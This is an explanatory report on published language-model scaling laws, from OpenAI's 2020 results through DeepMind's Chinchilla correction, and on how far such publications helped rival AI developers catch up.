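# Published scaling results and how they helped competing AI developers

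## What is a scaling result, and how can it help a rival?

A scaling result is a measurement of how an AI model improves as its developer uses more computing power, trains it on more text or makes it larger. Several of the companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have published such measurements since 2020, and their competitors read them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the best-known early set in January 2020. Google's laboratory DeepMind corrected it in 2022, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published detailed accounts of cheaper training in 2024 and 2025. In this report, leaders are the most capable developers at a given date, and followers are those that reach the same capability later. People disagree about whether publication mainly helped followers catch up.

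The companies act as if this knowledge were useful to their rivals. When OpenAI released error measurements for its own models in November 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. That month, its rival Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Both statements show what the companies believe, but they don't measure how much a rival would have gained.

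### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens before it. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, and training changes them in small steps to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

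Loss is the model's average error at this prediction task over a test text. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero, so a lower loss is better. Some developers quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of 10, meaning that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

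These figures describe a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a very large amount of text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. Two products with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ a good deal in use.

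Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a standard language model it is approximately

C ≈ 6ND

The six comes from counting. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The return pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, so four more operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this estimate in OpenAI's first scaling paper, and Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, applied it to GPT-3, the company's large model of that year. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

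C ≈ 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ operations, because the unrounded parameter count was 174.6 billion. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about ten years to do that many. The formula omits attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, which typically took less than a tenth of the total computation in models of that period. In designs where each token uses only some of the parameters, N is the number each token uses.

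### What a power law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from N, D or C. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss followed a power law in each quantity so long as the others were not holding the model back. For compute, well spent, the formula has the form

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

where C₀ is a constant and the exponent α came out at about 0.05. Multiply C by ten and the loss becomes 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89 of what it was, a fall of about 11 percent. The next tenfold increase removes 11 percent of what remains. Halving the loss at this exponent would take 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase.

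An 11 percent drop in loss is a bigger improvement than it sounds. It would take a model's loss from 3.0 to 2.67 and its perplexity from 20 to 14.5. But the regularity of the improvement is more attractive to a developer than its size. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so a team can train a series of cheap models, draw a line through their results, and estimate what a run a thousand times larger should achieve before paying for it.

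Researchers now usually add a floor to the formula, L = E + K·C^−γ, where E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Curves with and without a floor may fit the same small models almost equally well but predict different losses for the large models that developers spend the most money on.

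The same fits help developers choose a model size and an amount of data. Many combinations of N and D use the same amount of compute, and developers can use the fit to find the compute-optimal one, which gives the lowest loss. Barkeshli and colleagues note that developers also use scaling laws to test new methods. If models with a new technique reach the old loss with a third of the compute, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain of three, because getting the same improvement without it would have taken three times the compute.

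### What a competitor can take from a publication

A scaling paper can give a competitor confidence that scaling will be worthwhile, a rule for allocating a budget, a technique with its settings, or proof that something can be done. Many papers contain more than one of these, and each helps a different kind of reader.

Confidence matters because a developer must commit the money for a large training run before anyone sees the model. A trend that has held across several orders of magnitude gives it more reason to expect the run to succeed. OpenAI used its own results this way. Brown and colleagues cite the smooth trend in loss when they explain why a model ten times larger than earlier ones of its type might also get better at learning new tasks from a few examples. A rival can use the same argument, but acting on it takes a great deal of compute, or investors willing to pay for it, and engineers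 who can keep a very large training run going. A compute-poor developer, meaning one with about a tenth of the largest budgets or less, can mostly use the curve to estimate how far behind it will stay.

A rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data is useful at almost any scale, since small and large developers alike waste compute on a badly proportioned model. To follow the rule, a rival needs some test runs of its own and enough text, which may be more tokens than it has collected. Kaplan and colleagues caution that the constants in their fits depend on the vocabulary and on how the software cuts text into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. A rival can therefore reuse the method of fitting more reliably than the fitted numbers. If the published rule is wrong, a rival that follows it will also divide its budget badly.

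A rival can use published techniques and settings somewhat like a recipe. The GPT-3 paper has a table of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with the number of layers, the batch size (how many tokens the model processes between adjustments) and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is). It shows that OpenAI cut the learning rate from 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model to 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the one with 13 billion parameters, and raised the batch size from half a million tokens to two million. Each such number spares a rival some trial and error. To use these results, a rival needs engineers more than compute, and a method that saves compute may be most useful to developers who have little of it.

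An existence proof discloses that something can be done without explaining how. OpenAI's 2024 chart for its o1 reasoning model is the standard example, and the loss figures of November 2026 are a newer one. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined those figures, which cover 13 OpenAI models tested on text from the company's own code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. A competitor learns from this that a steep improvement was possible. It cannot tell how much of the improvement came from additional compute and how much from better methods, because the trend is measured over time, not against compute. It also cannot compare its own models without the same test text. An existence proof removes the worry that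 there is nothing to find, but a company still needs researchers who can find the method and spare compute for failed attempts.

A rival always needs some capability of its own to use a published result. Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that copying an idea takes time and effort even when its originator gives it away, and that firms do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill needed to keep up with the state of the art. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) start from a similar premise in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They argue that a publication most benefits people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it for themselves. They were writing about people who might misuse AI research, and they don't support the argument with measurements. Applied to companies, it suggests that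 well-funded developers somewhat behind the leaders gain the most, since a hobbyist cannot use the result and a close rival may already have it.

### What rivals would have known anyway

Suppose a developer publishes a result in January that a rival would have found and put to use by July. The paper saves the rival at most six months, plus the cost of the experiments it can skip. The saving may well be smaller. If the rival's engineers take until March to apply the result, it saves four months. If another laboratory would also have published the same finding in April, and the rival would have been using it by June, the saving falls to three months. If the rival has no chips to train on until August, it saves no time.

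The counterfactual effect of a publication is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so dates alone are weak evidence of the effect. A company that releases a similar model eight months after a publication may have followed it, or may already have been halfway through developing the model when the paper came out.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that a reader would have obtained anyway, whether by discovering it, by hearing of it from others in the same position, or because someone else published it. They say that researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard the possibility that someone else will, and consider what they would want the whole field to do. Suppose five laboratories each publish a finding because one of the other four would have done so. Each paper on its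 own has almost no effect, but the five together may have a large one. An estimate of a single paper's effect can therefore be a bad guide to the effect of a custom of publishing, and vice versa.

### Gains for everyone and gains for followers

Knowledge of an algorithm is what economists call a non-rival good, because one company's use of it takes nothing away from another's. A publication can therefore help every developer without changing the gaps between them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so many more people could do it. The performance effect raises the performance that any given budget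 can buy, including the largest. While a follower is reaching last year's frontier for less money, the leader can apply the same improvement to more compute and advance the frontier.

A published technique can help both a leader and a follower in absolute terms without changing their relative positions. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute, the follower has 1, and both know the same methods. If a university then publishes a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of three, the two companies train as if they had 30 units and 3, and the leader is still ahead by a factor of ten.

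Suppose instead that the leader had discovered the technique and kept it secret, giving it 30 units of effective compute to the follower's 1. Publication raises the follower to 3 while the leader stays at 30, so the gap narrows from thirtyfold to tenfold. If the follower's effective compute grows tenfold every two years, its capability lag, the time it takes to reach a score the leader has already reached, falls from about three years to two. The remaining tenfold advantage is in chips, which a paper can't transfer.

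Publishing a scaling result can also widen the gap between developers. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to extract inaccessible ore. Because the company owns deposits of that ore, it profits even if competitors copy the method. A company with far more chips than its rivals is in a similar position when it publishes evidence that scaling works. Pilz and colleagues add that the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others, which extends their lead even as older capabilities spread. The lead shrinks where performance approaches its maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which even the largest budget could improve them very little.

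The model from Pilz and colleagues is conceptual, and the slopes of its curves aren't based on measurements. It first assumes that everyone has equal access to improvements, but the paper later drops this assumption because leading developers had become reluctant to publish their advances by 2023. Only a relative gain narrows the gap between a follower and the leader, but it is harder to establish from the record because it requires knowing what the leader already had as well as what the follower learned.

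### The main cases

- January 2020: OpenAI publishes scaling laws for language models.
- May 2020: OpenAI describes GPT-3, including its size, training tokens and compute.
- March 2022: DeepMind's Chinchilla paper finds that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.
- March 2023: OpenAI announces GPT-4 and withholds almost all detail about its design, data and training.
- September 2024: OpenAI shows that the scores of its o1 reasoning model rise with compute, and withholds the method.
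- December 2024: DeepSeek describes the design and training cost of its V3 model.
- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes a training method for its R1 reasoning model and lets anyone download the parameters.
- November 2026: OpenAI publishes the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5.
- December 2026: Anthropic responds with a loss curve for its own models.

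## What did the 2020 scaling laws tell other developers, and what did they do with it?

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI predicted that language models would keep improving smoothly as they grew, and advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on a larger model and only a little on more text. Over the next two years, companies in China, South Korea, Israel, Britain and the United States trained models of roughly GPT-3's size or larger. Most of them seem to have copied GPT-3, and there is little sign that they used OpenAI's formulas to decide how large to make their models or how much text to train them on.

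### What OpenAI measured

The OpenAI team trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, in sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers that the network can process. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and it totaled about 20 million documents, or 23 billion tokens. Some runs used all of it, and others used as little as 22 million tokens.

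From these runs the team fitted three power laws, one for each resource that might be in short supply:

| Scarce resource | Fitted loss | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16 percent |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20 percent |
| Compute (C) | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11 percent |

Compute here is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Compute has the smallest exponent because extra compute must be split between a bigger model and more training, whereas each of the other two formulas assumes that everything else is plentiful.

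The team also found that, with the number of parameters fixed, the network's proportions hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3 percent of that of a model with 48 narrower layers. A rival could therefore choose whatever shape ran fastest on its chips and skip a long search for the best one. Brown and colleagues used the finding this way when they fitted GPT-3 to their available hardware.

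### Dividing a larger budget

The best model size, according to Kaplan and colleagues, grows in proportion to C^0.73, and the number of training tokens in proportion to C^0.27. For a developer with ten times the compute, this means:

- parameters: 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times as many
- tokens: 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times as many

Under the 2020 scaling laws, a developer whose best model has 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens should use ten times the compute to train a model with 5.4 billion parameters on about 37 billion tokens. The increases in parameters and tokens multiply to ten, as they must if compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With a hundred times the compute, the developer should make the model 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text.

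Researchers usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. The OpenAI team found that larger models learn more from each token, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Reaching a given loss therefore takes less compute if developers train a very large model and stop early, when its loss is still about 10 percent above the level at which it would settle. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2 percent of that level, the team estimated that stopping early reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters and 65 percent less compute.

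A rival only needed to get close to the recommended model size. According to the team's fits, any model between 0.6 and 2.2 times that size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same result.

The team also warned that their scaling laws would eventually contradict each other. A model overfits when it matches its training text so closely that it predicts new text less well. The team estimated that to prevent this, data should grow with model size as N^0.74, which works out to C^0.54 in terms of compute. But under the allocation rule, data grows only as C^0.27. They calculated that the contradiction would appear at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters. They expected the laws to fail at or before that point, though they thought the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also had no theory to explain the laws, which made it hard to know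 when to trust them.

### The models that followed

GPT-3 came four months later and used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute. The table below compares its size and training data with those of the large models that competitors announced in 2021. The last column shows roughly how the 2020 formulas would have divided each model's compute between model size and training data.

| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Training tokens | Division under the 2020 formulas |
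|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 310 billion parameters, 150 billion tokens |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, April 2021 | 207 billion | unclear | – |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 320 billion parameters, 150 billion tokens |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, September 2021 | 82 billion | 300 billion | 180 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens |
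| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 650 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |
| Gopher | DeepMind, December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 440 billion parameters, 170 billion tokens |

The token counts for Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG come from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper. HyperCLOVA's 300 billion tokens are for the version in Naver's product; most of the published tests used a version trained on 150 billion. The last column uses Kaplan and colleagues' published constants, N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73 and D = 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27. C is half the model's actual compute, which assumes the batch size the team considered the best compromise between speed and compute use. With smaller batches, the formulas give still larger models. The constants depend on the tokens and text that OpenAI used, so the figures in the last column are only a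 rough guide.

Parameter counts became the usual way to compare these models. DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), presents the field's recent history largely as a series of such counts, from 345 million for Google's BERT to 530 billion for Megatron-Turing NLG. When the Israeli company AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1, a contributor to the forum LessWrong remarked in *New GPT-3 competitor* (2021) that it was barely larger than GPT-3, although earlier trends had pointed to a successor at least ten times the size. Between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest parameter count tripled, while the amount of training text fell slightly.

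Brown and colleagues cite the scaling paper as their reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical" when they developed GPT-3. They report that the 3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters. The GPT-3 version must therefore have been trained on far less text.

Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) do not cite the scaling paper in *Jurassic-1*. They describe their models as baselines inspired by GPT-3, and they took each model's learning rate and batch size from the GPT-3 paper. They also tried, in part, to reproduce GPT-3's mix of training data. Their main change to the network was to use 76 layers instead of GPT-3's 96, following a theory Sharir had helped develop. This change made text generation up to 23 percent faster. On a set of ten language tests, the 76-layer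 model and GPT-3 both averaged 66.7 percent.

Naver, the South Korean internet company, also started from GPT-3. In *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) chose sizes between GPT-3's 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, partly because OpenAI had published nothing about models in between. At the six smaller sizes that roughly match GPT-3 models, their learning rates are identical to OpenAI's. They cite Kaplan and colleagues only to note that their own models' loss followed the same pattern.

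Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) attribute their choice of design for PanGu-α, a Chinese model, to GPT-3 and some preliminary experiments. They wanted a Chinese model because GPT-3 had learned mainly from English and was available only through OpenAI's restricted online service. Naver's team similarly complained that Korean made up less than 0.02 percent of GPT-3's training data. Both teams knew from OpenAI's paper what this kind of model could do, but GPT-3 did not meet their needs. OpenAI therefore gave them part of the method and a reason to build their own models.

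### Where the 300 billion tokens came from

Four of the models in the table were trained on 300 billion tokens, though they ranged from 82 billion to 280 billion parameters. If the developers had taken the number of tokens from the scaling law, it should have changed with their compute budgets.

Brown and colleagues trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so even OpenAI did not get that figure from the allocation rule. For the compute used on the smallest model, which had 125 million parameters, the 2020 formulas give a model with over a billion parameters trained on about 20 billion tokens. Using the same number of tokens for every model made sense because the team wanted to see how performance changed with size alone. OpenAI's collection held about 500 billion tokens, so a shortage of text doesn't explain the figure. The rule for avoiding overfitting doesn't explain it either,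 because it gives about a trillion tokens for 175 billion parameters.

Jurassic-1 offers the clearest evidence that a developer copied GPT-3's figure of 300 billion training tokens. AI21 Labs used a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, which was five times the size of GPT-3's and included whole phrases such as "bank accounts", so Jurassic-1 needed 28 percent fewer tokens for the same English text. Three hundred billion of its tokens therefore covered about 1.4 times as much text as 300 billion of GPT-3's. A team calculating how much text its model needed would have had to account for this difference. AI21 Labs still used 300 billion tokens, and the natural explanation is that it took the number from GPT-3.

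Developers had sensible reasons to match the length of GPT-3's training run. Runs of the same length make comparisons with GPT-3 cleaner. It is also safer to borrow a learning rate along with the run length it was chosen for.

The evidence for PanGu-α is harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues list training steps and batch sizes that imply about 409 billion tokens, but their sampling figures imply totals from about 100 billion to 900 billion, depending on which part of the data is used.

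All five models with a known token count were smaller than the 2020 formulas recommend and trained on more text, so their developers cannot have taken their exact proportions of model size to text from the scaling law. They may still have taken from it the general idea that they could make a model much bigger without finding much more text. A team could pick up that idea without reading the original paper, because Brown and colleagues repeated it and showed that the power law held for another two orders of magnitude of compute. A missing citation is therefore only weak evidence that the scaling paper had no influence.

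### The scaling paper or GPT-3 itself?

Dates cannot separate the two effects, because no rival could have planned and trained a very large model in the four months between the papers. Ben Cottier made the most detailed attempt to separate them by other means in 2022, when he studied the spread of GPT-3-like models during a fellowship at the think tank Rethink Priorities. The project's summary, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, draws on case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven of them met the definition of "GPT-3-like" in Cottier's accompanying database. Under that definition, each token uses all of the model's parameters, and the training compute is comparable to GPT-3's or greater.

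Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research, read public documents and consulted about 30 people, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. The results are mostly one researcher's judgments. Cottier warns that the estimates often span an order of magnitude and that many of the conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

One of these estimates is that OpenAI's published settings saved a developer 8 percent of the compute needed to replicate GPT-3, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 20 percent. That is about $440,000, out of the roughly $6 million that Cottier thinks Meta spent on compute for OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3.

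Cottier first guessed that a developer spends 35 percent of its compute on finding good settings. A researcher who had trained large models at a company suggested about 10 percent. Cottier gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of the guess, which makes 16 percent. Cottier then halved that, reasoning that developers could have started from other published settings if OpenAI had kept its settings secret. The estimate rests on one expert's remark and two personal judgments, so the wide interval is appropriate.

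Volunteers at EleutherAI, an independent research collective, for example, wanted to replicate GPT-3 but had too little compute to try many settings, even for a smaller model, so they based theirs on OpenAI's. *GPT NeoX 20B*, their paper on the 20-billion-parameter model they completed in 2022, gives a learning rate of 0.97 × 10⁻⁴. This is between OpenAI's rates of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ for 13 billion parameters and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 175 billion, and much closer to the 13-billion rate, as the model's size would suggest. Cottier's best guess is that borrowing the settings shortened the project by two weeks, with an interval from zero to six weeks. The Rethink Priorities summary gives one month, with an interval from zero to three months.

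What OpenAI withheld probably mattered more to EleutherAI than what it published. Cottier estimates that the lack of open training code delayed the project by two months, and the lack of ready-made data by another four weeks. The lack of code delayed Meta, which had more engineers, by only about two weeks. Nvidia filled part of this gap by publishing Megatron-LM, software for training large models across many chips, which AI21 Labs and Naver both built on.

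Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up the development of GPT-3-like models, ahead of donated compute and open-source software. Interest surged only after people with access to OpenAI's online service began posting examples of what GPT-3 could do, so much of this publicity didn't come from either paper.

Publicity affected the largest companies differently from EleutherAI. In Cottier's judgment, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips they needed in 2020, but were not convinced that large language models would be useful or that the benefits of scaling were predictable. The scaling paper is evidence of predictability, and GPT-3 is evidence of both. As a best guess, Cottier estimates that knowing about GPT-3 advanced their work by six months, with an interval from 1 to 18 months, but could not determine how much of this came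 from the paper, the later excitement or inside information. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind had started scaling up language models before GPT-3, which then "did add an organizational push".

The citations and Cottier's interviews both suggest that GPT-3 had a larger effect than the scaling law. That is plausible, because an executive who would not commit millions of dollars based on a trend fitted to small models might do so after seeing a large model work. But the two are not independent, since OpenAI's confidence in building GPT-3 rested partly on the scaling law.

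### An inherited mistake

OpenAI's 2020 advice to put most new compute into model size was wrong. DeepMind showed in 2022 that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, and that OpenAI's result had depended on how it set up its test runs. Cottier says GPT-3-like models roughly followed the 2020 laws, and estimates that the corrected rule reduces the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third.

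Developers that copied GPT-3's ratio of model size to training data therefore repeated an expensive mistake, making their models too large for the data they were trained on. AI21 Labs used over 800 chips for many months to train Jurassic-1. Cottier estimates that the company could have matched GPT-3 with about a third as much computation. Oversized models also need more computation than smaller ones to produce each answer after training.

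The developers were unlikely to notice the mistake from their own results. Zeng and colleagues concluded that all three PanGu-α models were under-trained because their loss was still falling when training ended. But Kaplan and colleagues had advised stopping before a model finished improving, so anyone who accepted that advice would see a falling loss at the end of a run as a sign of efficient training. To discover the error, a company would have had to train many smaller models on different amounts of text, and copying GPT-3 allowed it to skip that work.

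The 2020 paper's warning that its scaling laws would eventually fail was also easy to overlook. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 9,900 petaflop/s-days of training compute, almost exactly the amount by which Kaplan and colleagues expected the laws to have failed. It was trained on half a token of text per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

HyperCLOVA was trained on 3.7 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the table and the closest to what DeepMind later recommended. Kim and colleagues wanted models of a more practical size for real products; Naver was not acting on doubts about the scaling law. Training a smaller model on the same number of tokens as GPT-3 happened to be a better use of compute.

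The error probably did little to change OpenAI's lead over its followers, because OpenAI had made it too. If a leader and a follower each waste two-thirds of their compute, the ratio of their useful compute stays the same. An incorrect result can set rivals back relative to its publisher only if the publisher finds the mistake first and keeps the correction secret. In this case a competitor, DeepMind, published the correction.

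## What did the Chinchilla paper correct, and who changed course?

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers were making their language models too large and training them on too little text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) concluded that a developer with more compute should increase model size and training data by the same factor. The results implied about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had 1.7. The researchers tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which outperformed DeepMind's own Gopher using the same compute and a quarter of the parameters.

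Developers changed their models more visibly after the Chinchilla paper than after OpenAI's scaling laws. Within about a year, large training runs grew from 300 billion tokens to a trillion or more. The developers with the largest budgets had been wasting the most compute, so they had the most to gain from the correction.

### How DeepMind measured the trade-off

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models in their analysis had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's test models in 2020 had fewer than 100 million. They estimated the best way to divide a compute budget by three methods:

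- They trained models of each size for four different lengths, and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each one. Within a budget, a larger model has to make do with less text, so the loss fell at first and then rose again as the models got larger. The lowest point gave the best size.
- They fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs.

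The best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.50 according to the training curves, C^0.49 according to the fixed budgets and C^0.46 according to the formula. OpenAI's exponent was 0.73. With ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.50 makes both the model and its training data 3.2 times larger, whereas under OpenAI's rule, most of the increase went into the model. DeepMind repeated the fixed-budget analysis on two other datasets and got exponents of 0.50 for a different collection of web pages and 0.53 for code.

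The fitted formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the floor that no model can get below. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from its limited training.

Compute is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a developer can enlarge the model only by cutting the text. This lowers the size term and raises the data term. The total is lowest where the two effects cancel out:

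α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Substituting D = C/6N and solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and size and data grow at the same rate. The fitted values differ slightly, so this method gave 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data.

The familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the training-curve estimates. By these estimates, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with 175 billion on 3.7 trillion.

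### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind used the three methods to estimate the best model size for the amount of compute it had used to train Gopher, and the estimates ranged from 40 billion to 70 billion parameters. It then trained a model with 70 billion.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
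| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

GPT-3 had scored 43.9 percent on MMLU. Professional-level forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4 percent by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four.

Chinchilla and Gopher are only two models, and Hoffmann and colleagues had no comparable runs at sizes in between. Besides changing the ratio of text to parameters, they trained Chinchilla with a newer version of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training) and a more precise copy of the parameters. In smaller tests, the two changes together lowered the loss, so they probably account for part of Chinchilla's advantage.

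A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the ratio of model size to training data. For 10²¹ training operations, the 2020 rule gives a model of about 4.7 billion parameters, and DeepMind's rule gives about 2.9 billion. DeepMind trained a model close to each size, with the same settings and proportions, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### GPT-3's budget, spent again

OpenAI used about 3.15 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3. At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, so

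C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters

D = 20N ≈ 1 trillion tokens

In DeepMind's formula, GPT-3's limited size adds about 0.06 to the loss and its limited training data adds about 0.25, so training on more text would have helped it far more than adding parameters. With 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, these amounts would be 0.09 and 0.18, and the predicted loss would fall from 2.00 to 1.96.

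The smaller model would also need less than a third of the computation for each token it generated. But OpenAI's text collection in 2020 held about 500 billion tokens, only half of what the new rule required. A rival that wanted to act on DeepMind's result needed engineers who could collect and clean far more text. Hoffmann and colleagues called for more attention to building datasets.

### Why OpenAI's answer was different

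DeepMind attributed the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best when the decline ends as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made shorter runs look worse than they should have, and therefore made additional text look less useful.

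Later experiments suggest other causes. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's method and then changed it step by step. They analyzed over 900 training runs on two datasets, using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, reproduced | 0.84–0.86 |
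| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50–0.52 |

The starting figure is above 0.73 because OpenAI's uncorrected exponent was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size.

OpenAI's count left out the last layer, which converts the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This made little difference for large models, but in the smallest ones the last layer accounted for up to 90 percent of the computation. Because the count was too low for small models, it rose too steeply as models got larger, and the best model size seemed to grow faster than it really did.

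Warmup is an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. Some of their small models should have finished training before warmup ended, but needed extra text to get past it. This made small models appear to need a lot of data and large ones comparatively little. The batches were also too big for small models, which got only a few hundred updates when trained on the right amount of text for their size.

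Porian and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and their final setup reproduced DeepMind's result without lowering the learning rate. They conclude that DeepMind's explanation was wrong, although they agree that lowering the learning rate produces better models.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis almost entirely with algebra. They took DeepMind's formula, removed the embedding parameters from the count as OpenAI had done, and simulated models in OpenAI's range of sizes. The simulated exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They then trained five models with at most 5 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

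Pearce and Song consider the counting method, combined with small test models, the main reason earlier scaling results differed from DeepMind's. Porian and colleagues found that warmup and tuning mattered too. Their larger experiments are better evidence on this point, because Pearce and Song did not test warmup length. Both papers support DeepMind's rule.

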